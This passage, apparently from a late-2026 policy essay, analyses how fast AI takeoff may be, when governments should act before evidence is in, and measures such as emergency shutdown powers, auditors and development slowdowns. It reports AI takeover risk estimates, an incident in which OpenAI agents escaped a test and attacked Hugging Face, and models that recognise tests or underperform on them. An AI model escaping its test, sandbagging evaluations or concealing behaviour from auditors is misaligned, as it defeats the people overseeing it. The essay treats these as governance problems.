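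Christiano's view has also changed. He once expected the gap between very powerful AI and overwhelmingly powerful AI to last years rather than months. In November lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could not stop them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) relays his estimate of a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

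Much of Christiano's argument rests on an analogy with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed similarly. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computation. This concession matters because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment that needs a lot of computation. Christiano also says that he has no quantitative model and that any number he gives is a subjective opinion.

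Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He splits the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, more capable AI supplies more research labour, and he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed. In the second, that labour adds to the total research effort. Progress had roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computation, which he thinks rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, though a shortage of computation could still slow progress later. In the third, more research effort produces more capable AI, and he raised his estimate of this stage's strength only a little.

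He concludes that an intelligence explosion "could go either way", but adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated again. For this he cites a calculator from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the table, a steady doubling time of two months instead of four closes the window after 12 months, sooner than in the moderately accelerating case, so a legislature could run out of time even without an explosion. If a software-driven explosion does happen, superintelligence would be about a year away, according to a simple model of Davidson's that Lifland and colleagues used.

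These forecasters are not typical, even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small, closely connected group, and reports that most of the community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. They also influence one another, so several of them revising their forecasts in the same week is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

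Some of the movement may also be an overreaction to one chart. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's conclusion also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much it weakens Ord's objection.

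### Who expects a slow one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because turning a new method into reliable products takes a long time, and organisations take even longer to change how they work. On this view, progress in the laboratory is a poor guide to effects in the world, and regulators would have time to see problems and respond through their usual processes.

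Naam reaches a similar conclusion by looking at real work at OpenAI and Google. That work is far messier than the benchmarks, and the tasks AI can complete in it are much shorter. If the loop depends on AI doing real research and not just passing tests, his evidence suggests that AI is less capable of that research than METR's chart implies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for dangers that depend on wide adoption, such as an AI system making bad decisions in thousands of hospitals. It is weaker for dangers inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research the day they finish training it, without having to persuade cautious customers. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Both sides can be partly right under Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, since AI research could take off while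 the economy adapts slowly. A law on how hospitals use AI could then take four years and keep most of its value, but a law on AI companies' internal research would come too late if it took that long.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A delayed law keeps a larger share of its value in a slow takeoff, but the total danger may also be larger, because people live with each level of capability for longer. The next table gives the total risk if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year in every case and doubles six times, and if the response removes all the remaining hazard when it comes.

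| Case | No response | Response after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (12-month doublings) | 9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Steady (4-month doublings) | 3% | 0.3% | 3% | 3% |
| Accelerating (each 20% shorter) | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

If nobody responds, the slow takeoff is the most dangerous of the three. It is safer than the steady takeoff only if people use the extra time. A perfect law that took effect after about four and a half years would lower the slow takeoff's risk to 3%, the same as the steady takeoff's.

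The comparison assumes that a month at a given level of capability is equally dangerous however quickly AI got there. This probably understates the risk of a fast takeoff because, as Rodriguez points out, when each model arrives sooner, developers have less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one. But for the total risks to be equal, the monthly hazard at each level would have to be about seven times as high in the accelerating case as in the slow one.

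A slow takeoff may also weaken the alarm that gets laws passed. Congress acted within weeks after the attacks of 2001 and the collapse of Lehman Brothers because each was a sudden shock. If AI caused a series of moderate incidents over six years, people might get used to them, and companies and their customers would have more time to grow dependent on the technology and resist restrictions. Economic figures might not raise alarm either, since AI could be close to transforming the economy while total output was still growing by only a few percent a year.

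A longer takeoff gives people more chances to learn from incidents, and legislators who fail one year can try again the next. A fast takeoff might not produce a useful warning. Christiano worries that the way companies and governments assess risk is too immature to show when things are going wrong, and they could spend most of a 15-month window arguing about whether the takeoff had started.

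## When is it worth acting before the evidence is in?

A fast takeoff would be hard to recognise in time, which is a reason to act early. But a government that acts early may not know what to forbid, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

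The dilemma is worse for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's effects on cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. A government could therefore act on deepfakes today based on past cases, but could wait a very long time for comparable evidence about losing control of AI.

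### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, who criticised the June order against Anthropic, is one of the best-known defenders of "permissionless innovation". On this view, people should be free to try new technologies by default, and governments should deal with harms as they appear. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance has to make a strong case that it will cause serious harm. Thierer argues that people usually adapt to new technologies, and that policies designed to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones.

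Early rules can target the wrong thing, as a motoring law based on the 1906 Royal Commission would have done. They can also protect established companies. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that when the largest AI companies call for regulation, they partly hope friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would take half of a start-up's $10 million budget. If that forced the start-up to close, repealing the audit requirement two years later would not reverse the closure.

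The benefits that a rule prevents are harder to see. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean worse treatment for patients, but the fall shows that even the prospect of a legal change can discourage inventors. Because liability usually applies after a harm has happened, dealing with harms as they appear can discourage innovation too.

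Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that national security measures such as export controls and investment screening restrict innovation at first and later distort what regulators learn from other countries. If Shen is right, adopting these measures early could prolong the lack of knowledge that makes acting early risky.

The case for permissionless innovation is strong when the possible harms are visible, limited and repairable. Thierer himself would allow precaution against threats that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore disagree largely about how much evidence of such a threat a government needs before acting.

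### A break-even rule

How much evidence is enough depends on what a government loses by waiting. Let V be the full protective value of a response if the danger is real, C the cost of the response, including the benefits it prevents, and p the probability that the danger is real. The retained share, R, is the fraction of the protection left if the government waits for proof before responding. The possible results are:

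| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | V − C | −C |
| Wait for proof | RV − C | 0 |

If the danger is real, the government pays C either way, so acting now gains (1 − R)V. If the danger isn't real, acting now wastes C. Acting now is therefore better on average when

$$p(1-R)V > (1-p)C$$

or, solving for p, when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + (1-R)V}$$

V and C have to be in the same units. Suppose that if the danger is real, there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and the response would remove a third of that risk. V is then $100 billion. If the response costs $5 billion, V = 100 and C = 5 in billions of dollars.

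The table shows the minimum p at which acting now is worthwhile if waiting for proof delays the response by 24 months. V is 100 throughout, and each window contains six doublings of the hazard.

| Hazard doubles every | R | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 95% | 17% | 51% | 81% |
| 7 months | 84% | 6% | 24% | 56% |
| 4 months | 0% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

At a cost of 5, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance the danger is real should wait if the hazard doubles every 12 months, but act if it doubles every seven or four months. Two people who agree about the evidence and the cost of a law can therefore disagree about whether to pass it because they expect different takeoff speeds.

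The table exaggerates this difference because it uses the same V for every response. If the hazard starts at the same level in each case, the 12-month case contains about three times as much total danger as the four-month case. Adjusting V for this changes the figures for a cost of 5 from 51%, 24% and 5% to about 26%, 16% and 5%.

The rule also assumes that a response takes effect as soon as the government decides to act. If a law takes 12 months to make and waiting for proof would take another 12, the thresholds become 61%, 30% and 5%, with V at 100 and C at 5. The four-month case hardly changes, because a law that arrives after 12 months keeps 89% of its value, while one that arrives after 24 months keeps none.

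### What the rule leaves out

The most important omission is that an early response may work less well than a later one. In the earlier example, an early rule would remove 20% of the hazard and a better one, written two years later, would remove 60%. If the early rule blocks the better one, it provides only a third of V. The later rule would still provide 95% of V if the hazard doubles every 12 months and 84% if it doubles every seven, so waiting is better in both cases even if the danger is certain. If the hazard doubles every four months, the later rule comes too late to help, and acting early is worthwhile if p is above 13%.

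The result changes if lawmakers can replace the weak rule with the strong one after two years. The early rule then adds a third of the protection that waiting would have lost, and the condition becomes

$$p \times \tfrac{1}{3}(1-R)V > (1-p)C$$

The thresholds are now about 76%, 49% and 13%. A weak rule may therefore be worth adopting if lawmakers can replace it later, even when the same rule would be a mistake if they couldn't. This assumes that replacing the rule costs nothing extra and that the companies it favours don't block the change.

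Waiting may also fail to produce proof. Suppose there is a 50% chance that proof of a real danger will appear within the two years, and that the government never responds without it. With the original V and C, the thresholds fall from 51%, 24% and 5% to about 9%, 8% and 5%. The drop is largest in the slow case because a two-year delay there loses only 5% of the protection if a response follows, but all of it if no response ever comes.

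Proof is likely to be hard to get. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A period without a catastrophe is also only weak evidence against a small risk of one. If someone thinks a danger is 50% likely to exist, and it would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, a year without one should lower their estimate only to about 49.97%.

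The rule gives equal weight to gains and losses of equal size, so a 1% chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1%. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, which lowers the p at which they should act. The rule also doesn't account for who pays for a precaution. The developers and customers who pay may not be the people it protects, which could make a worthwhile precaution hard to pass.

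### Learning by waiting

Two economic models address how a society should use a technology while it is still learning about the harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back.

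In this model, each year without a disaster makes people think the technology is less likely to be harmful, however little anyone uses it. The damage in a sector is proportional to the new technology's productivity, on the reasoning that more capable AI can also do more harm.

A sector should switch when the gain today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

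$$Q_N - Q_O > p\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(k-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates. If the technology is harmful, the chance of a disaster within a year is about $\lambda$. The chance that a sector can't switch back is $\eta$. The discount rate, $\rho$, measures how much less people value future output than present output. The damage in the sector is $k$ times its output. The expression in square brackets is the present value of what society loses if the sector is trapped.

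Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful, in which case a disaster occurs after 20 years on average. A sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and damages range from one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

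These paths start slowly and then speed up. In the 2.6% case, the condition implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, but that about 77% should have switched by year 40, compared with about 30% in the faster case. If no disaster occurs over those 40 years, the belief that the technology is harmful falls from 20% to about 3%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more promising technology should spread more slowly when the damages from a disaster would exceed what a sector produces with it. Faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging, and it also makes future output so large that a short delay matters less. When damages are smaller than the sector's output with the new technology, faster growth should lead to faster adoption.

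The 60-year figure depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the 4% discount rate. With growth at 2.6%, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times the current year's loss, or 1/(0.04 − 0.026). At 3.8%, it is worth 500 times as much. The model doesn't work for growth of 4% or more, because future output would then have infinite value, so it can't be applied directly to an economy that AI doubles in a year. It also assumes that the new technology starts out only as productive as the old one, so little is lost by waiting at first.

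The case for some delay depends less on these choices than the number of years does. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and the most dangerous sectors may adopt it first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could harm democracy but be profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. A temporary ban in the sectors where the social damage could be greatest can correct it, if regulators know which sectors those are.

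### Learning by doing

Gans objects that many harms don't become apparent just because time passes. He calls the Acemoglu and Lensman assumption "lab learning", since people learn about the harm without using the technology in the market. In his own two-period model, society learns by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so the chance is 50% if half the economy adopts AI and zero if none of it does.

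Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of b in each period but causes damage of d if AI is harmful. If people can reverse adoption, and w is the weight they give to the second period, the expected value of adopting fully in the first is

$$b - pd + w(1-p)b$$

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI if it turns out to be safe. If it is harmful, people stop using it and get nothing more.

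Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and w is 0.9. People should adopt AI only if p is below 25% without any learning, or below about 39% with learning. If p is 35%, they expect AI to do more harm than good in the first period, with an average net loss of 0.4, but they should still adopt it because the chance of discovering that it is safe is worth 0.585.

If people can't reverse adoption, the best choice in the model is to adopt AI in only part of the economy. With the same numbers, they should adopt it in about 69% of the economy when p is 20%, and about 45% when p is 27%. Without learning, they should adopt it everywhere in the first case and nowhere in the second. The chance to learn is therefore a reason for optimists to slow down and for mild pessimists to try the technology on a limited scale.

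The table gives Gans's general results, comparing first-period adoption with what would be best if nobody could learn anything.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | faster | slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | no change | slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In both models, irreversible harm gives optimists a reason to slow down. The models differ on whether a society that delays will learn what it needs to know. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot answers an exam question, but not how schools and students will behave once everyone has a chatbot. A pause may only postpone the discovery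 of such harms. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead.

Gans accepts that lab learning works when lab conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. Tests of hacking ability arguably meet this condition too, since a model that can break into a realistic copy of a computer network can probably break into a real one. But such tests can be dangerous. OpenAI was running one when its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

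Neither model suits a catastrophe that a single AI system could cause. Both assume that damage grows with adoption, so limiting AI to 1% of the economy limits the damage to about 1% of what full adoption could cause. That assumption is reasonable for lost jobs or bad schooling. But if one company's internal AI system could cause a global disaster, keeping it out of the other 99% of the economy would offer little protection. The disaster might also be the first clear evidence of the danger, which would come too late to prevent it.

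*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers learning from deliberate tests, such as limited trials and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it under controlled conditions. After the tests, the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw it. This lets the regulator gather evidence without waiting passively or releasing a system just to see what happens. The approach is only as reliable as the tests, so it would offer weak protection against a model that behaves well because it recognises them.

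### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects well enough to get early decisions right, so he recommended decisions that people could correct later. In Genus and Stirling's account, a decision made under ignorance is good if people can discover and repair a mistake quickly, and if the mistake costs little more than the right choice would have. If nobody knows what a repair would cost, an option with low fixed costs is safer because people lose less money when they abandon it.

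Collingridge applied this test to tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. All four took a long time to build, came in large units, and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, so mistakes were slow and expensive to correct. He preferred systems made of many small units, even if they were somewhat less efficient, and wanted societies to keep several technical options available.

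Advanced AI passes only parts of this test. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Yet if a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files. The same model could therefore be easy or impossible to control, depending on how its developer releases it.

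Gans makes a related argument for supporting several AI designs. If one design turns out to be harmful, regulators can steer companies towards another only if someone has developed it. He cites nuclear power, where military requirements favoured some reactor designs over others that might have been safer. Public money for neglected designs could reduce this problem before anyone knows which harm will occur.

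Winter and Bullock take a similar position on regulation in *Radical Optionality*, arguing for radical efforts to keep options open if transformative AI is possible. Keeping an option open requires more than delaying a decision, because a government also needs the means to intervene. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among these means. A government can build some of them before it knows exactly what it will have to control. A trained inspector, for example, remains useful if the danger turns out to be cyberattacks instead of biological weapons.

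### Genus and Stirling's reassessment

Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge's approach is still valuable, particularly his emphasis on human error and his suspicion of confident experts. They want people to judge a technology partly by whether they can reverse it, whether it leaves room for alternatives and whether those it affects have a say. But they criticise him for not explaining how to identify the people affected or give them real influence over powerful companies and governments.

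Collingridge's method could also make the pacing problem worse. He thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes make it harder for one group to impose a bad technology on everyone else, but they also make laws harder to pass, as American supporters of AI rules have found. Genus and Stirling see a similar tension between taking small steps and dealing with urgent problems such as climate change. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but concede that the tension remains.

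Just Security raises the objection that flexibility could mean acting only after the harm is done. This is a serious problem if the first error could be final, because trial and error works only when people survive their mistakes and can do better next time. Small steps don't help if each one carries a risk of catastrophe. Fifty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, give a total risk of about 39%.

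Collingridge's principle still gives some guidance in such cases, because some errors are easier to correct than others. A government that wrongly blocks a model's release can usually permit it later, but one that wrongly permits the release of a model that escapes human control may be unable to correct the mistake. The principle would then favour restricting the model first, even though Collingridge's general preference for small steps might seem to favour trying it.

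This doesn't justify every restriction. Some losses from delay are irreversible too, such as when a patient dies before AI helps discover a treatment. Restrictions can also outlast the emergency, as happened with the temporary surveillance powers that Congress made permanent after 2001. But unlike losing a year of medical progress, losing control of AI systems may leave a society unable to change its policy.

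Even a reversible rule protects people only if someone can correct it in time. If updating an ageing rule such as the EU's compute threshold took two years, that would probably be soon enough in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the period of danger could be over before the new threshold applied.

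## Which measures would recover the protection lost to delay?

The table shows how much protection various changes would recover if the hazard doubles every four months and the danger window contains six doublings. In this case, a law with a 24-month lag arrives too late to protect anyone. The last column gives the remaining risk if the response removes all of the hazard once it takes effect, with the original risk set at 100.

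| Change | Retained share, R | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| Lag falls from 24 months to 20 | 51% | 49 |
| Lag falls from 24 months to 12 | 89% | 11 |
| First warning comes 8 months (two doublings) earlier | 75% | 25 |
| Doubling time rises from 4 months to 5 | 57% | 53 |
| Doubling time rises from 4 months to 8 | 89% | 22 |

Halving the lag and doubling the doubling time give the same R because R depends only on the ratio of L to D, which both changes lower from six to three. But slower growth leaves twice as much risk as halving the lag, since people spend twice as long at each level of danger. With the earlier warning, the window contains eight doublings, and six of them pass before the law takes effect, so R is $(2^8 - 2^6)/(2^8 - 1)$, or 75%.

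Modest measures work well together. A 20-month lag and a five-month doubling time would retain 76%.

### Shortening the lag

Legislators can do much of the slow work before a warning comes by letting officials act later without another vote. The simplest such power is to update a threshold, as the European Commission can already do with the AI Act's compute threshold. The July 2025 version of SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that later became law, let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

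The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a similar power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, recommends letting the official lower the compute threshold instead. That seems right for safety. Raising the threshold would keep the law from covering too many ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it would not help with smaller models that better methods make dangerous.

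Officials with delegated powers can still be slow. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, suggests that the statute include default rules that take effect if the agency is late, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Companies would then have less to gain from delaying the agency. However, legislators would have to write reasonable defaults in advance, when they know least about what to require.

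Emergency powers can shorten the lag much further. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The Secretary of Commerce would have to state the reasons for an order and defend it at a quick hearing if the developer asked for one. This would address some of the complaints about the June order against Anthropic. But without renewal, the two orders would last at most 135 days, little more than one four-month doubling period, so officials would need to have a lasting measure nearly ready.

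*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would not require the Secretary to act on a warning. Only the private verifiers of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. The bill also gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents. The commentary contrasts the office with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can use subpoenas to find out why an aircraft crashed.

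The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began during such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would apply immediately while a court reviewed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would instead require the government to go to court before halting a system. Holding a hearing first better protects companies from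 a mistaken or malicious order, but it adds delay. Neither Congress nor California had enacted any of these emergency powers by early December.

Public agencies may also lack the skill to use their powers well. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as a remedy. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators could change their tests as models changed, without waiting for a new public rule.

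The FRONTIER Act uses part of this idea. It would require each of the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a company that can choose its own verifier has a reason to pick the more lenient one.

Auditors already feel this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The California panel, which included Hadfield, suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. It also wanted the state to revoke the licences of auditors that were not independent or expert enough.

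California has enacted the beginnings of such a system. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verifiers and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed both laws in September and told state agencies to hurry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' application criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. The system is meant to speed up regulation, but setting it up will take roughly eight to 15 months.

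Regulators could also use AI themselves, for example to search a company's records for signs that it trained a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that AI is especially suited to confidential audits because people can wipe its memory afterwards. This could speed up inspections, but it would not resolve disagreements in Congress. An auditor who relied on the model under investigation might also miss whatever it was hiding.

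### Getting an earlier warning

SB 53 requires developers of large models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York have similar laws. California's panel wants to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. If the panel's change shortened the whole lag by 13 days, the law in the original case would retain about 7% of its value instead of none. If the lag were already 12 months, the same reduction would add less than one percentage point.

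Which incidents companies must report probably matters more than how quickly they report them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, and Newsom asked for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The FRONTIER Act would require reports of any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that vague terms can delay a reporting duty for years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later a "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

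Companies can't report what they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outside evaluators working inside a company might notice some dangers sooner. They could also see unreleased models, which were important evidence in METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post objected that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access once an audit threatened to limit its training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Such a right seems a better model for AI, because an evaluator is most useful when the company would prefer not to have one. In his September order, Newsom asked whether California should require on-site auditors, but the state had not required them by early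 December.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose looking for warnings that come before any incident. Experts first choose an event to prepare for and list the technical milestones on the way to it. They then draw a map of which milestones make others possible. Finally, they pick out the "canaries", milestones that lead to many others or that progress can't bypass. For example, if software's poor grasp of language limited automated election manipulation, progress in detecting feelings from text might be a canary.

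Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at the main abilities needed for economically useful work. They drew the map themselves, using interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning. One of their three candidate canaries was "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. It would be hard to say when AI acquired this ability, but a milestone is useful as a trigger only if people can agree that AI has reached it.

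The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with its "Automated Coder" milestone, which AI reaches when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI. By the time everyone agrees that this has happened, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A warning that comes eight months earlier does not bring the law forward if people spend those eight months arguing about it.

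Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their maps would be uncertain and that a canary might leave little time to prepare. A good map could also speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on next. They still think it is better to monitor a few false canaries than to miss a real one. That is reasonable when a warning leads only to closer monitoring, but a restriction would need stronger evidence because a false alarm would do more harm.

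Kornbluh reports that a framework proposed by Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. If those safeguards applied automatically when a model reached a new level, officials would not need to write a rule after each warning. They would still need to test the model and check that the company had complied.

### Slowing the growth

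A government could also slow the technology. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would gain an extra year or two. If slower growth lengthened the 24-month window by one year, a two-year law would retain 76% of its value. With two extra years, it would retain 89%.

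The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways the United States could do this alone. All would rely on auditors with extensive access to AI companies.

| Proposal | Example of a rule | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may use their computing power only to run models for outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data, and staff could still make existing models cheaper to run |
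| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies might train on data from customers' use, and some safety research also makes models more capable |
| Older models for research | Only AI that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Regulators must define when training ends and what counts as AI research |
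| Limit on risk | Each company may create a risk of no more than about 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will put pressure on the assessors |

The second proposal requires companies to publish the research they do with their safety allocation, because safety research is hard to separate from other research. A company could secretly use the allocation to make its models more capable, but it would have to share the results with its competitors, so it would fund all of the work and get only part of the benefit. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% while regulators learn what companies need to keep secret.

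The third proposal would have little effect if AI was contributing little to research, but a large effect if a feedback loop was accelerating. People who disagree about takeoff speed might therefore still agree to it. One reader of the post worried that new models would become more capable for months before anyone learned how they behaved in real research.

The AI Futures Project considers the fourth proposal the best if regulators can carry it out well, because it would reward companies for becoming safer and not just slower. But the example limit is far from safe, since three companies that each created a 1% risk every month for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%. The group accepts that only because its example assumes a 75% risk from an unrestricted takeoff. It also warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, which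 would be harder with a fixed share of computing power.

Measures to slow growth also take time to adopt. If they raised the doubling time from four months to eight immediately, the two-year law would retain 89% of its value. It would retain about 70% if they took effect after 12 months, and about 50% if they took effect after 18.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require slower development today with little preparation. One reader disagreed, arguing that no statute clearly covers limits on computing power or training, that the courts would probably reject the use of emergency economic powers, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, not reduce it. The reader estimated that a new statute and its rules would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency laws in days.

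The June order against Anthropic relied on an old power, but it only restricted foreign access to a product. Limiting how an American company uses its own computers would be a much bigger step, so the first reader is probably right that it would need a new law. Four to six years is a plausible estimate for passing a disputed law, but a law could pass much faster in an emergency, as the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue did.

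Another objection is that if the United States slows down, China could take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too, and it would give American companies time to protect their models from theft. The group concedes that the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone. An international agreement could gain much more time but would take longer to negotiate. If it collapsed, companies could use the computing power built up in the meantime for a very fast takeoff.

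Neither Congress nor California had enacted a limit on the pace of AI development by early December, and the companies that paused earlier in the year did so voluntarily. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement, and California's panel wants the state to be able to cap it. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Donald Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

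### Approval before release

The measures discussed so far leave companies free to release a model until somebody stops them. If a regulator has to approve each model before release, a slow review delays the product instead of the protection. Once such a system is in place, L is close to zero for any danger that begins with a model's release, provided the review detects it. Supporters such as Kornbluh compare this with drug regulation, in which the company has to prove that its product is safe.

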